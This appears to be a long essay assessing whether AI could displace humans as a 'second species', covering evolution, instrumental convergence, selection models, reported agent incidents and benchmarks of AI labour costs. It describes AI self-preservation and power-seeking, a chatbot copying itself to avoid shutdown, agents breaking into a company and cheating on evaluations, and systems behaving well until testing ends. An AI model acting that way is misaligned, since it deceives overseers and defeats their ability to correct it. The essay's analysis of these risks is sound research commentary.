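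Henrich's equation separates keeping knowledge from adding to it. A developer can copy a trained system exactly, so α is zero and nothing is lost, even if there is only one copy. But exact copies do not vary, so β is also zero and nothing improves. A million copies of one system would add to knowledge only if they tried different things and if they or somebody else could tell which results were worth keeping. The doubts that Vaesen and colleagues raise apply here too, so we can't assume that a million copies would innovate a million times as fast as one.

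If humans won by trade, AI systems that specialised and exchanged work efficiently could outcompete them without any single system being smarter than a person. In Horan's model, the Neanderthals lost because they hunted the same game as humans but were outside the trading network. People today are in a better position because they own the companies that run AI systems and are also their customers. They would resemble the Neanderthals if AI systems traded mostly with one another while using land and energy that people also need.

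Chu's model adds the time and resources required for one more member of the population. Raising and training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas copying an AI system takes minutes at most. But every running copy needs chips and electricity, which limit the number of copies much as land limited the number of hunters. If the law guarantees people a fixed share of land and energy however many AI systems there are, Chu's φ is low and people are not displaced. If resources go to whoever can put the most workers on them, φ is close to 1, and a small difference in the time and resources required for each new member could eventually leave people with almost nothing.

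### Can the step from chimpanzee to human happen again?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the common comparison of AI and humans to humans and chimpanzees is misleading, because humans gained language that can express abstract ideas and technology that each generation improves, and chimpanzees have neither. He calls each a step from zero to one, and says that nobody can take such a step twice. People can already predict the motion of the planets and harvest energy on an enormous scale, so a better mind could only predict slightly more accurately and harvest more energy.

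Vinding adds that most of this change happened between early and modern humans, through culture, so better brains alone cannot explain it. He therefore thinks an improvement inside one machine is unlikely to suddenly give it a similar lead over everyone else. He does not claim that AI is safe, but he expects people to understand advanced AI far better than chimpanzees understand people, because physics, economics and game theory apply to any mind.

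His evidence that human ability already covers much of the possible range comes from chess. Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players' ratings. A beginner is rated about 300 and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, while estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. On that scale the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 below an opponent can expect less than 2% of the available points from their games, so even this smaller gap would decide nearly every game.

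Vinding is probably right that the step from no language to language cannot happen again, but one group can overwhelm another without such a step. At the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Mahdist soldiers and lost about 50 men. Both sides had language, writing and technology built up over generations. The Neanderthals also made tools, and in the models a difference of degree in trade, culture or fertility is enough to drive them extinct.

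*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* starts from a doubt similar to Vinding's. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, yet leopards still kill them, so the post suggests that people crossed some threshold, much as the case of elephants and moths did. Several commenters replied that AI systems could cross another threshold through speed, numbers and copying. One asked what it would be like to be awake for only one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual. Such a person would soon be overwhelmed by events, despite being as intelligent as before. An AI system that worked 30 times as fast as people would put them in that position, and 100,000 copies of it would do 3 million person-years of work in a year.

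The post agrees that AI systems would probably be much better than people at storing and passing on knowledge, but questions whether this could matter as much as the difference between doing it and not doing it at all. The answer may vary by field. In mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking, AI systems that did 3 million years of work in a year could leave people far behind. In farming or medicine the advantage would be smaller, because even the fastest thinker has to wait a season to see whether a new crop grows.

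## Would AI systems have goals that make them rivals?

Animals compete for food, territory and mates because natural selection favoured ancestors that competed well. AI systems have no such ancestors, and engineers build them to be useful to people. An AI system could therefore in principle be far more intelligent than any person and still have no goal of taking anything from anyone. If so, the comparison with gorillas fails regardless of who is more intelligent.

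In this debate, a system has a *goal* if it reliably chooses actions that lead to a particular outcome. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of winning, whether or not it feels anything.

### The evolved-drives objection

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun object that intelligence doesn't have to come with an urge to dominate. They argue that people link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank and have more offspring. In their view, intelligence is only a means to an end, as horns are, and AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct. They give the example of female Asian elephants, which are very intelligent but live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun conclude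 that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Steven Pinker made a similar case in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals because it evolved through competition. A designed system, he says, could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

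The objection combines two claims, that intelligence does not determine a system's goals and that designers can therefore give the system whatever goals they like.

Many people who worry about AI accept what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine could aim only to count the grains of sand on one island, and it would neither hate people nor care about them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a machine a goal that respects people.

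The second claim is about engineering, and it is much less certain. Developers of today's language models adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, rather than writing a goal into the program, and models with different aims can get the same score. For instance, if a company trains a customer service system on customer ratings, the system may learn to solve customers' problems or merely to flatter them, and the company does not choose which.

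Pinker thinks that people clever enough to build a very powerful AI would test it before giving it control, and that a truly intelligent machine would understand what they meant. The second point is hard to reconcile with his own argument that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If he is right about that, a machine can understand exactly what people meant and still not act on it.

### How a harmless goal could lead to conflict

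The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offered a reply that does not depend on evolution. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. In a talk he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that can plan ahead and whose only goal is to play good chess. If somebody turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. If it improves its own software, it will play better in every future game. If somebody changes its goal to playing checkers, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal. Computing power and energy would also help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from.

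Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He compares the tendencies to filing a tax return, which few people long to do but many do because not filing would interfere with other things they want. His own version of the argument, which he calls *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals because those help achieve almost any final goal. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

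Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a machine uses. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the machine loses nothing by using resources and has no other use for them, it has no reason to stop. Such a machine could harm people as the farmer harms beetles, by using up what they live on.

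The argument is strongest for a system that plans far ahead and has an open-ended goal. A translation program whose task ends when it finishes a page gains little from continuing to run after that. Bostrom also notes that a software agent may not try to preserve any particular copy of itself, as long as some copy goes on pursuing its goal.

The agent's power matters even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to calculate digits of pi and can use 100 computers if it cooperates with people. If it tries to seize more, it gets 10,000 if it succeeds and none if it fails. A weak agent with a 0.1% chance of success would get 10 computers on average by trying, so it does better by cooperating. A stronger agent with the same goal and a 10% chance would get 1,000 on average, so it does better by turning on people. Bostrom warns of this change, which makes good behaviour from a weak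 system poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A fleet of ships is more useful to a trader than a telescope, but not to an astronomer. He finds that the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which fits the example of the computers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He argues that the case for AI systems disempowering humanity needs a strong form of this claim, and that none of the leading defences, including the mathematical theorems, establishes one.

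Thorstad's distinction is important because power could be useful to a system without the system taking it from everyone. Laws, the resources required and the risk of failure can all deter it, as they deter people who would like to be rich from robbing banks. But instrumental convergence is a reason to expect conflict even without evolution, contrary to the evolved-drives objection.

### Could selection produce the drives anyway?

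Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection also acts on AI systems, so they may acquire the drives that Zador and LeCun think they lack.

Natural selection can operate without genes or bodies. Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some leave more descendants than others because of those differences, and descendants resemble their parents. He thinks AI systems meet all three: there are many models, some do better than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later versions. He expects competing companies and armies to adopt whatever works best and hand over more and more decisions to it. He also expects the resulting systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, because he thinks such systems will tend to outcompete others.

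He uses the word "selfish" very broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies it to any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. An AI system that helps to develop a cleverer but harder to understand successor counts as selfish, even if everybody involved was trying to be helpful. This breadth makes the claim easier to defend, but it also means a "selfish" system may have no drive to dominate.

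### The machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) uses an economic model to show how selection could work against people even if no machine wants anything. In the model, firms own machines, and the software in each machine divides the machine's output between consumption goods for people and new machines, which receive copies of the same software. People decide how much electricity each machine gets from a fixed supply.

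Suppose a machine wears out after a month and makes three units of output before then, where a unit is either a new machine or a basket of goods. An efficient machine makes two baskets and one machine to replace itself. Then a copying error creates a variant that makes an average of 1.1 machines and 1.9 baskets. If buyers can't tell the two apart, both get the same electricity. The efficient machines only replace themselves, while the variant's numbers grow by 10% a month. Even if the variant starts as one machine in a million, it becomes as common as the efficient machines in about 12 years.

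Another variant that makes even more machines can then displace this one. As the machines multiply, each gets less electricity and produces less, until every machine needs its whole output just to replace itself and nothing is left for people. Ely and Szentes prove that, unless buyers can see exactly how each machine's software behaves, this is the only stable outcome, meaning the only one that a few machines with slightly different software cannot upset. As in competitive exclusion, one type displaces another without fighting it, but here the displaced machines are the ones people would have preferred.

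If buyers can see the software perfectly, the market can solve the problem of machines that make too many copies of themselves. Buyers pay less for these machines, so owners give them less electricity and they die out. In the model, good but imperfect inspection does not work nearly as well, because the smallest cheats are the hardest to detect.

Suppose that inspectors measure how many machines each machine has made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and that errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. An efficient machine makes exactly one, so its reading never goes above 1.1. Buyers scrap all the offspring of any machine with a higher reading. The variant's numbers then grow each generation by a factor of

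h × G(1 + a − h)

where h is the number of machines it makes, a is the largest possible error, and G(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x. A variant that makes 1.05 machines gets caught 12.5% of the time. Its factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, so it dies out. A variant that makes 1.01 machines gets caught only 0.5% of the time. Its factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads. More accurate inspection slows the process down but never stops it.

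The result depends on the assumption that errors close to the limit are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, inspectors would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time and it would die out too. The model also leaves out governments, and nobody in it can rewrite a machine's software. People would presumably act long before they ran out of food. Ely and Szentes do not estimate how long the decline would take, and a very slow one would give people time to react. Still, the model shows that competition between profit-seeking firms is not enough to keep machines working for people, even when people can unplug any machine they like.

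### Evolution or breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they point out that dog breeding meets them too, and most breeds are gentle because breeders have long killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. They argue that *blind* selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, is what produces selfish creatures.

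Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated by that standard. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes. Companies also generally try to remove traits such as deceit.

They also dispute that competition makes products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set standards. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too. But airline passengers share the risk of a crash, whereas a firm that buys a ruthless AI agent to negotiate for it might gain even if the agent's dishonesty harmed other people. Its choices as a customer would then encourage developers to make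 dishonest agents.

The comparison with breeding correctly describes who makes the decisions at present, but it is less reassuring about what those decisions achieve. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which also applies to AI developers, who can reward a system for behaving gently but can't yet read its aims reliably from its inner workings. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing anything about genes. They also mention that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous. They warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and armies may want AI systems that kill.

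An intelligent system might also work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot would have a reason to hide its plans from anyone who might change its goal, even though it is not selfish by nature. Boudry and Friederich say that they leave instrumental convergence aside. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same paper, Boudry (2025) says only that he has come to find talk of AI "goals" misleading.

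The machines in Ely and Szentes's model are a borderline case of domestication. People supply what the machines need and can withhold it, but the machines copy themselves. Similarly, Boudry and Friederich consider house cats only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates.

| Condition | What it is needed for | Does it hold today? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems differ from one another | Any selection | Yes. Companies offer many models and versions. |
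| Some do better because of those differences | Any selection | Yes. Successful models attract users and computing power. |
| Later systems inherit traits from earlier ones | Any selection | Partly. Developers build on earlier models, but they also redesign them and borrow from rivals. |
| Systems copy themselves without human approval | Blind selection | Not as a rule. People decide which systems to build, release and run. |
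| Selfish traits build up without anyone correcting them | Selection that makes systems steadily more selfish | Uncertain. Developers test for such traits but may miss them. |

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, if the fourth condition were met, AI systems that "go feral" could become as ruthless as he fears. Such systems would copy themselves and compete for computing time and money without supervision.

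Researchers have started to study how that might happen. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes language models that replicate inside a controlled environment, which runs and trains them much as a living cell copies a virus. It found that selection made the models better at replicating, and that in longer lineages the content under selection adapted. But a lineage that learns to copy itself perfectly stops evolving, because it no longer varies. According to the paper, lineages of models that compete for computing power and energy are still far off.

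Human control could also weaken without any AI system escaping. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AI systems already do a substantial and growing part of the work of designing their successors. It predicts that people will keep control of AI reproduction at first, because they decide which systems get computing power. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems in charge of their own development would plan it, so selection would still not be blind. That is probably true, but it should not reassure people much, because the plan would serve whatever goals those systems had.

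### What current systems have done

An AI agent can go beyond its instructions for different reasons. It may misread them. For example, an agent told to free up space on a server might delete the only backups. Or its training may have rewarded the wrong thing. Omohundro's chess robot might contain a counter that records its wins, and if its designers told it to make that number as high as possible, it could raise the number without playing. Finally, a system may have an aim of its own that it carries from task to task, such as staying switched on. The second species argument is mainly about systems of this last kind, although the other failures can also do permanent damage.

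A well-known story shows how easily people confuse a goal given to an AI system with a goal of its own. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a test in which a chatbot that was about to be shut down tried to copy itself to another server, and he concluded that such systems want to survive as people do. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email in which the company said it was shutting the chatbot down because the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy. The email also included instructions the chatbot could use to copy itself.

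A chatbot that copies itself under these conditions is arguably following its instructions, so the test is weak evidence of a survival instinct. It is better evidence for instrumental convergence, since the researchers supplied a goal and an opportunity, and the chatbot worked out that copying itself would serve the goal. When the magazine asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he gave a similar argument about intelligent agents that can create subgoals. But few employers tell an agent that nothing else matters, and the test can't show how often a system would copy itself under ordinary instructions. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down, and a model can repeat that pattern without having any lasting aim to survive.

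Flawed incentives are a more likely explanation in some cases. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. The evaluation group METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. One would expect this from systems whose training rewarded high scores.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, added an account of 122 runs to this evidence in August 2026. Such an account can show what agents did beyond their instructions, but the same action can come from a misread instruction, a bad incentive or a lasting aim. To identify the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time. If the behaviour stops when they state the instruction more clearly, the agent had probably misread it. If the behaviour appears only where it would raise a score, training probably caused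 it. If the system has an aim of its own, the behaviour should appear across unrelated tasks, even where no instruction or reward favours it.

A system with a lasting aim and enough intelligence to recognise the last test would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. The other two tests mostly don't have this weakness.

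## Is AI better or cheaper than people at paid work today?

An AI system can take someone's job without having goals of its own. It only has to do the job well enough for less money, which is the third premise of the argument. AI already does some paid work as well as people or more cheaply, but the share varies across published tests, from about one project in six to nearly half of all tasks. The tests differ mainly in the kind of work included, how much context the AI system gets and who judges the result.

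### How long a task can AI complete?

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds at a given rate. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

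p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's data give a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An employer who needs four results in five to be right can therefore hand over tasks of about an hour, rather than 12 hours. The two horizons imply that k is about 0.6, and the same curve gives about 18 minutes for 90% success and about 20 seconds for 99%. The 99% figure is only a rough indication, because METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take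 many more very short tasks.

Horizons have doubled about every four months, which would turn one hour into eight within a year. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the error ranges of the old ones. However, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

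The measure no longer works well for the strongest models. METR had too few long tasks to test them, and in May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

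METR published its next set of measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

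Even a reliable horizon would overstate what AI can do in an ordinary job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people it times are more like new hires than employees who know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in practice. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

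### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more occupations, with 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital ones, including accounting and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

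The prompts contained all the necessary context, which made the work easier than it would be in an office. When OpenAI's researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours.

Much stronger models have come out since, but a higher score on a GDPval ranking does not always mean a better result against people. In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 4.8 an Elo rating of 1,890 and GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,769 in its GDPval ranking. The 121-point gap predicts that Claude Opus 4.8 would win about two-thirds of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show how often either model would beat a human professional.

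*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people on the 220 tasks. GLM 5.2, the best of the five models tested, saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time per task, counting zero hours saved for tasks it lost. It matched or beat experts about half as often when the experts had also used AI. However, an AI model judged these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked.

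The Remote Labor Index, a harder test, consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, the median project involves about 11.5 hours of work and is worth $200. Human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the AI agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

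One architecture project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of rendered from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. Zeinali and colleagues' results could be too favourable for the same reason, although their judge compared different kinds of work.

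The time horizon does not apply to these projects either, because agents failed no more often on projects that had taken people longer. Current models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

Part of the gap between the two tests exists because many of the freelance projects require professional software that AI agents still operate badly. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. An accountant, for example, also has to find out what a client needs and notice when the client has left something out.

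AI progress appears to be broad and gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI improved gradually across most of the tasks, with little sign of jumps from poor to excellent in a few narrow areas. Gradual progress would give workers some warning, but its breadth would leave them fewer kinds of text-based work to move into.

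### Can AI agents do original research?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work that takes people months and has no answer key. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model credit, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

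The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then discarded them after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the credit unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of changing the design.

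Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But none of the AI reviews that the agents obtained during the work recommended acceptance either, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. Together with METR's result on test design, this suggests that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing.

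### What does a finished task cost?

When OpenAI announced GDPval in 2025, it claimed that the best models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. These figures compare one attempt by a model with a finished piece of human work. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes, worth $361 at typical wages. An attempt by GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about $0.76, but someone then had to spend 109 minutes, worth $86, checking whether the result was good enough.

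Suppose that an expert checks the model's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task again. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the average cost as

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the price of the model's attempt, R is the cost of checking, H is the cost of the expert doing the task, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. They treat the work as good enough when graders prefer it to the professional's, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5. The average cost is then 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307. That is 15% cheaper than the expert working alone, rather than 99% cheaper.

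| Chance that the model's work is good enough | Average cost per finished task | Compared with the expert alone ($361) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | $402 | 11% more |
| 24% (break-even) | $361 | The same |
| 39% (GPT-5) | $307 | 15% less |
| 70% (assumed) | $195 | 46% less |
| 90% (assumed) | $123 | 66% less |
| 100% (assumed) | $87 | 76% less |

An attempt by GPT-4o, an older model, cost only about 7 cents, but using it cost more than not using AI at all. Even a model that never failed would cost $87 per task if someone still checked its work. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that, because checking takes time, this work could go at most 3.6 times as fast with GPT-5.

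The comparison makes AI look more expensive than it is for three reasons. It leaves out any checking of the expert's own work, which many employers would also pay for. It uses the typical wage, though experts this experienced probably earn more. It also assumes that a weak draft has to be redone from scratch, when someone could often correct it. But the comparison also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the checker misses.

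Most of the possible saving therefore depends on whether an employer can stop checking. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing work as bad or catastrophic, so up to 18% of everything it produced was unusable. An employer who never checked would save $86 per task on checking and an average of $65 on redoing unusable work (18% of $361), or $151 in total. Skipping the check would save money overall only if each piece of unusable work did less than about $840 of damage ($151 divided by 0.18). A muddled presentation probably does less damage than that, but a wrong diagnosis could do far more.

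Lijo models how reliable AI has to be before checking its work stops being worthwhile. In his example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. An error takes ten minutes to fix before the work goes out and ten hours afterwards. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. An employer would need 352 checked drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the model's error rate was below that. While checking is still worthwhile, a better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, because a sensible checker spends less time on each draft as the model improves.

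### Prices and energy

Developers charge for AI by the *token*, a short piece of text, and the price per token for a given level of ability has fallen steeply. But the best models often process far more tokens per task, so a task can cost more even when tokens are cheaper. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the price of one attempt at a GDPval task rose from about 7 cents to 76 cents. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $7.09 per task in its own coding tests, but those tasks differ from GDPval's, so comparing the figures does not show how fast prices are rising.

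For office tasks like those in GDPval, even $7 would be small compared with the cost of checking. The freelance projects are different because agents run for much longer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects were worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each. Running it on every project could therefore cost up to $36,000 and would produce about 38 acceptable results, which freelancers would have delivered for about $23,000. The actual cost was lower because many projects did not reach the limit, but it doesn't include paying anyone to identify the acceptable results.

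Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50, so each acceptable project cost at most about $600, roughly what a freelancer would charge. AI was therefore not clearly cheaper in 2026 for a whole batch of freelance work. An employer who knew in advance which projects AI could do would save a lot, since one attempt costs at most a quarter of the average price.

A brain and a model use similar amounts of energy on office work. Zeinali and colleagues measured an average of 0.43 megajoules per GDPval task for GLM 5.2. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 0.48 megajoules in the 404 minutes an expert takes on such a task. The comparison is rough because the model often failed, and the figures leave out the energy used to train it and to run the rest of the expert's body and a computer. At typical prices, 0.43 megajoules of electricity costs one or two cents, so energy use matters little when choosing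 between a person and a model for a task like this.

### How much of their own work do AI companies leave to AI?

AI companies know best how to use their own systems, but they also have a commercial reason to exaggerate the results. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol as having helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI did not mention this in its 81-page technical document about Sol.

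Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026, considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff had answered quickly, and a person's speed on some tasks is not the same as the company's speed. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work but no faster at the rest, they finish the whole job about twice as fast.

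METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

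METR's estimate is better evidence than a staff poll because METR is an outside group, but readers cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

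A company can speed up this much without AI doing any researcher's whole job. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI would soon do more of the work by itself. Similarly, in experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but could not produce research worth publishing.

### Physical work and everyday use

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out manual labour, so their scores don't apply to electricians or to most of what nurses do. Robots have welded car bodies for decades in factories where every part arrives in the same position, but an electrician in an old house may find wiring that isn't on any plan. Robots are also harder to multiply than software. A company can get the work of a thousand more AI bookkeepers by renting more chips for an afternoon, but someone would have to build, deliver and repair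 a thousand robot electricians.

Many people have started using AI even though it is still unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they paid, and it finds rising demand for AI skills across the economy. But the number of users is a poor guide to how many people AI has replaced, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who uses it to do a colleague's job.

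## Can people keep pace by working with AI?

An unarmed person is no match for a mammoth, but people with spears hunted mammoths successfully. Tools have added to human power ever since, and one reply to the second species argument is that AI is the latest tool. If so, an AI system working alone should be compared with a person who uses AI, rather than with a person who doesn't. People keep pace for as long as the person with AI does better.

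Unlike earlier tools such as spears, an AI agent can finish some jobs without a person's help. On those jobs, a person working with the agent adds only the difference between what the two achieve together and what the agent would have achieved alone. That difference has to be worth more than the cost and delay of involving the person.

Suppose an AI agent writes a market report worth $500 to a client, and an analyst could spend a day raising its value to $700. If she charges $150 and the delay costs the client $30, hiring her leaves the client $20 better off. Then a new agent writes a report worth $600. If the analyst can still only raise its value to $700, she adds $100 and the client does better without her, although she is as good at her job as before.

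### How long did people help chess engines?

Chess has an unusually long record of people competing and cooperating with machines. In the Elo system, a chess program (or engine) can expect to score, per game,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

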